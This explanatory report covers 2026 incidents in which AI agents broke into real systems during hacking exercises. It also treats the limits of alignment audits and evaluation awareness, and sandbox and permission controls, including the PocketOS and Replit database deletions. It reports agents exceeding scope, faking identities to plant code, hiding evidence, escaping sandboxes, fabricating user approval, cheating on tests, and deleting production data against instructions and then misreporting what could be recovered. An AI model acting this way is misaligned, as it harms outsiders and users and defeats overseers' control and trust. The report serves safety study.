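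In the last case, the test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model looked for another target, broke into a real company's systems, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of this at the time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed either.

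### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models arguably had good reason to mistake real systems for simulated ones, since their developer had told them they were offline. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, still attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration, but announced a deeper analysis.

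In that analysis, published on September 9, Anthropic took back much of what it had said in July. The company now sees two kinds of misalignment in the models. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic also concedes that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said.

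Anthropic took the tool results Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the systems were real, while the original model was busy with a task and often didn't address the question. Still, in 72 percent of its actions, the original model described what it saw as simulated.

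Anthropic also cut transcripts at chosen points, changed something the model had just read, and let the model continue from there many times. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, stronger signs that the target is real should stop it.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the network was real | It said far more often that the target might be real (88 percent, up from 11), but still acted outside the test about 45 percent of the time |
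| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the target was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
| Research model | The real company's name replaced by an invented one | It never stopped, compared with 5.5 percent of reruns with the real name |
| Research model | Permission to end the task if the environment failed | It gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target |
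| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real and years old | Almost no change: 67 percent still interacted with the target, compared with 69 percent before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23 percent interacted with it, nearly all of them only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | None interacted with it |

The results for Mythos 5 are the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. Signs that the network was real changed what the model said much more than what it did, and only an unmistakable statement stopped the upload. Reminders about the scope of the task also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time after three more turns of its own work. This is worrying for long tasks, where an instruction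 from the user may be hundreds of steps old.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but rarely questioned whether it had permission. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it acknowledged every time that it had no authorisation.

The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, now looks mostly like luck. When researchers restarted the run from that point and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of attempts. It backed off every time they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real.

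These experiments have limits. The reruns start partway through, so the model may be continuing a pattern already in the transcript. AI graders classified the model's behaviour, and in the longer reruns another Claude model simulated the results of its actions. Anthropic therefore trusts the differences between conditions more than the exact rates. It has also given METR access for an independent investigation, for eight weeks with an option to extend.

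Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but one decision about training probably contributed. It had trained a version of Mythos 5 on exercises that included impossible tasks, where the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Employees found a version trained without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of the exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while the released model averaged 4.1.

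### The UK test with the internet switched on

The UK incident is a useful comparison because AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access, to measure what they could do in realistic conditions. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The agents' activity had begun three days earlier, on July 25.

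AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The difference in rates is weaker evidence of a difference between the models than it looks, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

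In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but warns that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 tried to coordinate with other agents and conceal evidence. It left public messages offering to collaborate, and when someone challenged its code, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. Anthropic wrote that Claude never tried to do either in the company's own four incidents, but that statement does not cover AISI's test, which Anthropic plans to assess separately.

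AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its scope. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought models with safety training needed such instructions. But in other runs, the agent acted the same way even though it had what it needed to solve the exercise as intended. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were real.

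### Misconfiguration or misalignment

Much of the evidence still supports Anthropic's July diagnosis. Anthropic's four incidents would not have happened if the network had been closed as intended. The models had false information from their developer, an instruction to break into something and no list of permitted targets. A working way to quit might have prevented two of the incidents, since the early Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up and the research model gave up as soon as the rules allowed it.

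But the misconfiguration explains only how the models could reach outsiders, not why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real or why Mythos 5 dismissed its own warning on weak grounds. It also can't account for the other incidents. OpenAI's agents had to break through restrictions to get online, and their instructions limited them to one specified weakness in the target. AISI's agents had internet access by design. In most of these cases, an agent couldn't finish its task by permitted means, or thought it couldn't, and kept going anyway. Misalignment is therefore the better explanation of the behaviour, though the open network explains some of the damage.

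Agents at work will often face similar obstacles, such as missing files, broken tools and vague instructions. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. That is plausible for harm on this scale, but in Anthropic's later simulations agents also tried to get out of sandboxes during ordinary coding tasks, and the first warning sign at OpenAI came from an agent trying to fill in a spreadsheet.

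All of these tests ran without production safeguards, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often a released product would behave this way. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that its products' standard instructions and harness can reduce the tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Both companies argue that their automatic checks would have caught much of the activity.

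The Claude models in the incidents disclosed in July still had their usual safety training, however, and it did not keep them from breaking into real companies' systems. Even a hundredfold reduction in the number of attacking agents might not have been enough at OpenAI's scale. It would have left about seven of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, and according to METR, a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

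## What does testing before release catch and miss?

Anthropic's four incidents all happened during hacking exercises that the company regularly runs to measure a model's abilities before release. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its separate tests of how models behave had not revealed any sign of misconduct this severe. The worst evidence about Claude Mythos 5's behaviour was in the records of a test of its hacking skill, and nobody was looking for it there.

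### What developers test

Ability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, such as breaking into a machine or helping to make a weapon. Developers usually run them with the production safeguards off, and sometimes on a "helpful-only" version that they haven't trained to refuse. A model could spoil such a test by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a check of 800 transcripts that found no sign that sandbagging had affected the results. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards.

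Behaviour tests measure what a model does when it could act well or badly. Some consist of harmful requests that the model should refuse. In others, researchers tempt the agent to misbehave. In one coding test, they leave the solution in the files and check whether the agent admits to finding it. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70 percent of the time.

Developers also test whether an outsider can use prompts to get around a model's safety training or hijack the model with planted instructions.

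An alignment audit puts a model in many staged situations to see whether it acts against its developer's or user's intentions. It is the test that should have given warning of the incidents.

### One audit, step by step

Thousands of realistic work sessions would take people far too long to stage by hand, so Anthropic uses other AI models to do it. People write most of the scenario descriptions, and the audit of Mythos 5.1 drew on about 2,100 of them. Suppose one says that an agent has to repair the invoice program, that the customer database is locked, and that a colleague's password is lying in a nearby file. (The scenario is invented, but the procedure is Anthropic's.)

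An investigator model writes the system instructions for the agent under test, poses as the employee, supplies the tools and makes up their output. When the agent requests a list of files, the investigator invents one that includes the file with the password. If the agent leaves the password alone, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try again with a tighter deadline. It can also write an earlier turn in the agent's name, in which the agent opens the file, to see whether the agent carries on from there. A single session may contain dozens of such conversations. In some sessions the tools are real and run on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code.

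A judge model then reads the session and scores it on several dozen qualities, such as using tools recklessly, falsely claiming to have finished a task, and bypassing a required approval. Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions per model and averages the scores. The judge scores nearly every session on every quality, so a conversation about personal finances also gets a score for political propaganda. The absolute scores are therefore hard to interpret, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models.

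The judge in the audit of Mythos 5.1 was Mythos 5, which had explained away signs that it was on the real internet during its own incident. A judge with that habit might be slow to notice it in another model. Anthropic checks whether its models grade a transcript more leniently when told that Claude wrote it, and found no clear bias of this kind in Mythos 5. But that check would not reveal a problem that both the judge and the tested model tend to overlook.

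### What the tests find

Some of the audit's findings match what happens in real use. It rated Mythos 5.1 as slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to get around approval steps, and Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's sessions found real examples. In one, the system required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the agent made up a quotation from the user granting it.

Anthropic found another fault by reviewing the training itself. A small share of the training tasks showed the agent a login screen without giving it a password and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then tested its models on similar tasks that did not have this flaw in training. Every released model tried to guess the login details in every run, and in about 20 percent of runs Mythos 5.1 also made more serious attempts to break into the test machine. About half of all the computer-use training environments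 encouraged or allowed some kind of cheating.

Anthropic temporarily removed those environments from future training runs, but this did not change Mythos 5.1. Testing can find a fault early enough for the developer to report it, but too late to fix it in the model about to be released.

### Rebuilding the summer's incidents

After the incidents, Anthropic used its auditing software to build three new scenarios and ran eight released models through them.

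In the capture-the-flag scenario, the agent gets a hacking exercise on a simulated internet that it can solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. The results come from 150 runs.

The sandbox scenario involves more ordinary work, such as software development and data engineering. The agent cannot complete its task without probing or breaking through the boundary of its sandbox.

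The third scenario is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The agent cannot complete its task honestly, and it can find a message board where other agents left notes on how to carry out the attack. Anthropic made the weaknesses easy to exploit so that the result would depend on the agent's willingness rather than its skill.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
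|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 variant trained to reward hack | not reported | not reported | 38% |

Mythos 5 is by far the worst in the hacking exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often. On a separate test of biased reasoning, Mythos 5 did slightly better on average than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. How the models compare therefore depends a good deal on the scenario, and Anthropic has reservations about using these tests to rank its models precisely.

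The bottom row shows a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking. It attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, so the scenario can bring out the behaviour, at least in a model prone to it. Without this result, the zeros in the last column would mean little, because a crude scenario might not lead any model to attack. The result also supports OpenAI's account of its own incident, in which training had rewarded shortcuts.

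### How far to trust the 82 percent

Anthropic gives several reasons not to treat these figures as forecasts. The investigator was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission.

Another reason is that the agents had correctly concluded that their surroundings were fake. In 76 percent of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 appeared to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 percent, it treated the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people on it as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that they were in a simulation. The investigator may have revealed the simulation, for instance through messages from supposed humans that read as if a language model had written them.

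This last reason is a weaker excuse than it seems, because Mythos 5 had drawn the same conclusion on the real internet. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If an agent is willing to do harm when it believes nothing is real, other people's safety depends on that belief being correct.

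Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates because every model faced the same kind of investigator. The drop from 82 percent for Mythos 5 to about a third for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is too large to be chance. The newer models were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion. But the investigator adapts to each model's replies, so a difference of a few percentage points between two models means very little.

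### Why the audit missed Mythos 5

When Mythos 5 was released in June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rated its behaviour about level with that of Opus 4.8, a little below Mythos Preview's and above that of any other earlier Claude model. Later that month, Anthropic (2026) corrected the card's summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed assessment. In September, after the incidents, the company raised its risk assessment back to "low" for the new Mythos 5.1. In the rebuilt hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8, despite their similar ratings in the system card.

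The June tests caught part of the problem. They showed that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that it was aware it was breaking the rules. They did not show how far it would go. Anthropic explains that it had never tested a hacking exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated.

Averaging can also hide such a problem. Suppose 20 of 4,100 sessions bring out a dangerous behaviour, and the score in those sessions rises from 1, the best, to 10, the worst. The average over all sessions rises by only 0.04.

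A small difference of this kind mattered when Anthropic chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It released one trained without exercises in accepting failure and penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. This version did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time than the one trained on the exercises, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between past runs, and the scores were still close to those of Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes its mistake to "imperfect information".

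A gap within normal variation could mean that the two versions are equally safe, or that one is much worse in situations the test barely covers. There was some reason to suspect the second here, because both training changes made the model more likely to carry on when it should stop or ask. In Anthropic's defence, it had little evidence at the time that the exercises helped. Their benefit became clear only in experiments it ran after the incidents.

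### How many clean runs are enough

Even a test that includes the right situation can miss a rare failure. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. After *n* runs without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

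To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a developer would need about 30,000 clean runs. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 100 failures a day for a product that handles a million tasks daily. The runs in Anthropic's incidents took at least 10 hours each, so 30,000 runs of that length would take at least 300,000 hours of agent work. This also assumes that every failure is detected. If the judge model misses half of all failures, the developer would need 60,000 runs with no detected failures.

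The same rule applies to the zeros in the Hugging Face scenario. Anthropic gives an error range of roughly 26 to 52 percent for the variant that carried out the attack, which is about the range expected from 50 runs. If each released model had a similar number of runs, a score of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6 percent. At OpenAI, where tens of thousands of agents were running, a far lower rate would have been enough to produce dozens of attackers.

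Anthropic's scan in July found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A test of 1,000 runs from the same mix would have found no bad runs about 96 percent of the time. Anthropic would have needed to inspect about 70,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad run. These calculations treat the runs as fully independent, but four of the six bad runs were repeats of one exercise. If those four count as one event, the rate falls to about one in 47,000, and a failure would be even easier to miss.

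In a milder case, an outside partner tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox from which it could send code to a compiler, a program outside the sandbox that turns code into a form the machine can run. In one of thousands of trials, the agent used the compiler to read files it should not have had access to. The partner later found in its older records that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity because the agent changed nothing and did not hide what it did. Still, Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, which scored zero in the sandbox scenario.

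A model could evade detection by misbehaving so rarely that a few thousand tests would probably show nothing, while millions of real sessions would still give it several opportunities. Anthropic therefore tests whether its models can limit an action to a very low rate.

Anthropic doesn't expect better audits to solve the problem of rare failures. It had Mythos 5 review a draft of the alignment section for Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5 wrote in its review that the list of the audit's blind spots left out certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could measure behaviours that rare, and called this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations".

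### Why a failure rate depends on the environment

The rate of one in 23,500 is specific to the mix of models and exercises tested. It comes from the 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and in most of them the agent probably had a working target and a task it could complete. When the exercise had no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82 percent of runs. In AISI's test, with internet access deliberately switched on, it took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of runs.

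The same tendency can produce both rates. If an impossible exercise like the rebuilt one came up once in 20,000 runs, and the agent did harm in 82 percent of those cases, the overall rate would be about one in 24,400, which is close to what the scan found. This is only an illustration, because nobody has counted how often such conditions arose and the scan covered several models. Companies should therefore expect more failures than the average implies if their agents often run into locked files and missing permissions, and fewer if their agents have clear tasks and working tools.

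For the same reason, a large number of sessions is falsely reassuring if few of them contain the dangerous condition. Anthropic's audit covers about 2,100 scenarios in about 4,100 sessions, or roughly two sessions per scenario. If only one scenario triggers a particular failure, two sessions without that failure rule out only failure rates above 78 percent in that scenario.

### Conditions the tests leave out

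Anthropic lists seven gaps in its audit. The scenarios don't unfold the way real work does, and flaws in a sandbox can reveal that it is staged. The audit has limited coverage of very long tasks. When a scenario calls for several agents, the investigator plays the others, which may not reproduce how real groups behave. Most sessions are in English. The audit doesn't examine whether a model misbehaves in subtler ways after someone has broken through its safety training. It also needs more scenarios with impossible tasks.

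Very long runs and impossible tasks played a part in Anthropic's incidents, and OpenAI's involved hundreds of agents working together. Anthropic already knew about all of this when it published the list on September 1. It is now adding runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents to its audits. The rebuilt scenarios have become a standard part of its testing, so the company has a good chance of catching the same failures if they recur, but the scenarios give less evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

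Small changes in the situation can have large effects. Anthropic also reran its incident transcripts with other models, which took over just before a harmful action. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time in the Mythos 5 transcript, but almost never in the transcript of the internal research model. A developer that had tested only the first transcript would have greatly overestimated how reliably Opus 5 declines. These tests cover a single turn, and the model continues from another model's actions, so they don't show how often Opus 5 would get into such a situation by itself.

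Tests also become outdated as models improve. Anthropic checked its computer-use training tasks for loopholes before using them, but it did so with older models that were too weak to find some of the loopholes Mythos 5.1 later used. Anthropic did not recheck the older tasks when its methods improved.

One remedy is to base tests on real work, and Anthropic starts some audit sessions from its staff's own sessions with agents. It does this sparingly because the audit could become too closely fitted to one situation, and because a transcript that one model produced looks unnatural to another.

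### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) warn in *EvalDetectBench* that this would undermine the test results that current safety frameworks rely on. Their benchmark measures how well leading models recognise tests and how easy each test is to recognise. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

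Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is, if the model behaves well because it suspects that someone is grading it. It can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model does harm because it thinks nothing is real, as the newer Claude models may have done in the rebuilt hacking exercise.

Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic uses a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, although the translations sometimes include invented details. In one audit session, Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It handled the conversation well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned a test, but at one point the tool's translation described it as a "reward-model scoring example".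 In other sessions, the translations suggested that the model knew it was being tested and broke the rules anyway.

The latest figures of this kind are for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43 percent of its audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. A score of 6 or higher means that the readings connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made. But Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how much less to trust the audit.

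A more direct approach is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that offers an easy way to cheat, adding one line at the start of the prompt to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 percent of runs to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent.

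The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. It may also underestimate the effect, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test even in some of the runs without the added line. On a wider set of tasks, the model cheated so rarely that peralice at first thought the graders had flagged honest runs by mistake. Closer reading showed that the flagged runs contained false claims about what the model's code did.

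Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested often makes little difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues showing that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. Similarly, being told about the test hardly affected Fable 5.1. If the result for Fable 5.2 holds up, the effect of awareness changed within a single model update, and a developer would have to measure it again for every new model.

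METR had raised similar concerns in early 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. It also knew of minor misconduct that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR still agreed that the risk of the model enabling a catastrophe was very low, but its confidence rested partly on the weeks Opus 4.6 had already spent in public use without a major incident. Public use exposes a model to far more real tasks than testing can, but it provides that evidence only after release.

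## How far do permissions, sandboxes and backups limit damage?

Because no test can rule out a rare failure, a company that uses agents has to decide how much damage one bad session could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. According to Anthropic, training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage only grows as agents gain abilities and access. Claude now routinely has enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, which the company would have rejected a year earlier.

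Permissions, sandboxes and backups address the damage, and they don't depend on the model's judgement.

### Limits that do not rely on the model

Least privilege starts with credentials. Programs often identify themselves with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. Whoever issues a token can restrict which systems it opens, which operations it allows and how long it works. The agent repairing the invoice program could get a token that opens only a test database and expires the same evening.

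A safer setup still is to have a program outside the sandbox add the token to approved requests, so the agent never holds it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox if the credential never enters it. The agent could still misuse the token's access through approved requests, so the token's permissions should be narrow.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out any password it can read, and one with open access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

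For agents that buy things, a spending cap sets the maximum loss. An agent using a card with a $500 daily limit can lose $500 if someone checks the account every day, and $3,500 if someone checks once a week.

Other limits make mistakes recoverable. An agent can try out a change on a staging copy, which is a separate version of the live system (engineers call the live system production). Delayed deletion hides data immediately but erases it only after a set period, which helps if someone notices the mistake in time and the agent's token can't shorten the delay. A backup should be kept under a different account from the original, and someone should practise restoring it before an emergency to check that it is complete and find out how long restoration takes.

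A written instruction such as "do not touch production" does not guarantee any of this, because the model may override it or fail to recognise that a system is production. Instructions are still worth writing, because a note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 every time in Anthropic's reruns.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, described how a coding agent deleted its production database on April 24, 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Another company, Railway, hosted the database.

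The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage unit that holds a database. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent sent one delete command, and Railway carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

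The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from Crane's customers, rental companies that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway eventually recovered the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell him whether that would be possible.

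Several limits could have broken this chain, and some of them only Railway could have provided.

| What happened | Limit that would have broken the chain | Who could have set it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume to fix a problem in staging | A staging copy in a separate account, sharing no volumes or names with production | PocketOS |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | File isolation, or no tokens stored where the agent can read them | PocketOS |
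| A token made for web domains could delete storage | Tokens restricted to particular operations | Railway |
| The token still worked | Tokens that expire, or that their owner cancels after use | Either company |
| The delete command reached Railway | Network isolation, if the task did not need a connection to Railway | PocketOS |
| Railway deleted the volume immediately | Delayed deletion, or a confirmation the agent cannot give itself | Railway |
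| The backups went too | A copy with another provider | PocketOS |
| For over 30 hours, nobody knew if the data was recoverable | A rehearsed restoration | Both companies |

Any one of the first six would probably have saved the database. The last two would have shortened the outage.

By Crane's account, nobody decided to give the AI agent access to production, though the Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames such a decision. In practice, the agent could access everything that any token on the machine could open, even if PocketOS hadn't meant to allow it.

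PocketOS had written rules, and the one the agent later quoted prohibited destructive git (version control) commands unless the user asked for them. The rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume, which isn't a git command, although the agent acknowledged that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule named. The agent's "confession" is weak evidence of why it acted, because it wrote the confession afterwards in answer to Crane's question. Crane's conclusion that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" doesn't depend on the confession.

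### What Railway disputed and what it changed

Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, one project or one environment such as staging. He conceded that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

However, a narrower token might not have helped. These restrictions control where a token works, not what it can do there. PocketOS used this one to manage its services' web domains, so it probably had to work in production. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread on Railway's user forum, dimau asked for a read-only token to give an agent. Another user answered that Railway had none and recommended instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which is the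 kind of safeguard that failed at PocketOS.

Crane pointed to Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS was therefore better protected than Crane knew, but the off-site copies didn't help the rental companies that Saturday because nobody could yet confirm that the data had survived.

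Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for deletions through the API, the interface for programs, which the agent had used. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. The delay would have let PocketOS recover its data, since Crane noticed the loss within minutes. It wouldn't help with a deletion that nobody notices over a three-day weekend, or with an agent that leaves the volume in place and overwrites the records inside it.

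Railway also encourages customers to connect agents through a dedicated server that issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's machine and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse those tools, and using the server doesn't remove an old token from someone's disk, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The agent at PocketOS got past Railway's existing protections by using a token it happened to find.

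### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent on Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them, had deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. His company, SaaStr, counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and Tom's Hardware quotes the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent ran the destructive commands anyway after its database queries returned no results.

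At PocketOS, the agent had to find a token before it could do any harm. Replit's agent already had access to live data because the development and live versions of the app used the same database, which SaaStr had not realised. Ordinary development work could therefore alter live data, and the only safeguard was the agent's compliance with instructions.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he recovered the data himself. A company therefore shouldn't rely on an agent that has caused damage to report what is recoverable. People need their own access to the backups and instructions for using them.

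Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better tools for restoring old versions, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was still in beta. Today, according to Replit, the agent can't modify the production database. For most apps it can read live data, but only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach production when the user publishes a new version. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. Replit can recover a deleted production database for seven days.

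This is a much stronger safeguard than eleven warnings, but it has gaps. It covers the databases that Replit manages, but an app can also use an outside database if the user has added its credentials. Under Replit's previous system, an app, its copy and the published versions of both all shared one database. Replit didn't shut down these shared databases until June 8, 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion. SaaStr also doubted that a planning mode could enforce a freeze, and considered this an unsolved problem on all such platforms.

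### Why isolation fails

Separating an agent from production works only if the agent can't get around the separation. A sandbox with no outside connections would be very hard to escape, but few agents could do useful work in it. A coding agent needs access to software packages, documentation and often a test server, and each of these connections is a possible way out.

The package store that OpenAI's agents used to get online before the attack on Hugging Face was a connection of this kind. OpenAI had given the agents one shared credential for it, so they could use it as a message board without exploiting a software flaw. They did exploit flaws to get online through it, including some that nobody had known about. In early July, OpenAI blocked the routes it had found, but within days agents were using a different flaw.

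On July 9 an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls, a second barrier, blocked it at first, but the agent then got around them through a flaw in the package store.

Isolation can also fail without any attack. In Anthropic's incidents, the network was open by mistake. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from human error or from several changes over days or weeks that seem unrelated to security. Forkast adds that the weakest parts tend to be the custom components a company builds around well-tested isolation software. Strong isolation can also prevent a company's own security tools from monitoring the agent.

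### OpenAI's two layers of network isolation

OpenAI first responded on July 20 by cutting off outbound access for all of these workloads. It then removed the package store from the environment. In its longer-term redesign, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine, including through a flaw nobody has discovered yet.

High-risk code must now run in a virtual machine, which separates it more strictly from the host computer. OpenAI adds two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one across the wider group of machines it runs on. Additional controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

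The benefit of a second layer depends on whether the two layers fail independently. If an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past each one, and the failures are independent, its chance of getting past both is 1 in 10,000. But if both layers allow traffic to the same service, a single flaw in that service could defeat both, and the second layer would add almost no protection. OpenAI's work on supporting services therefore matters at least as much as the extra layer.

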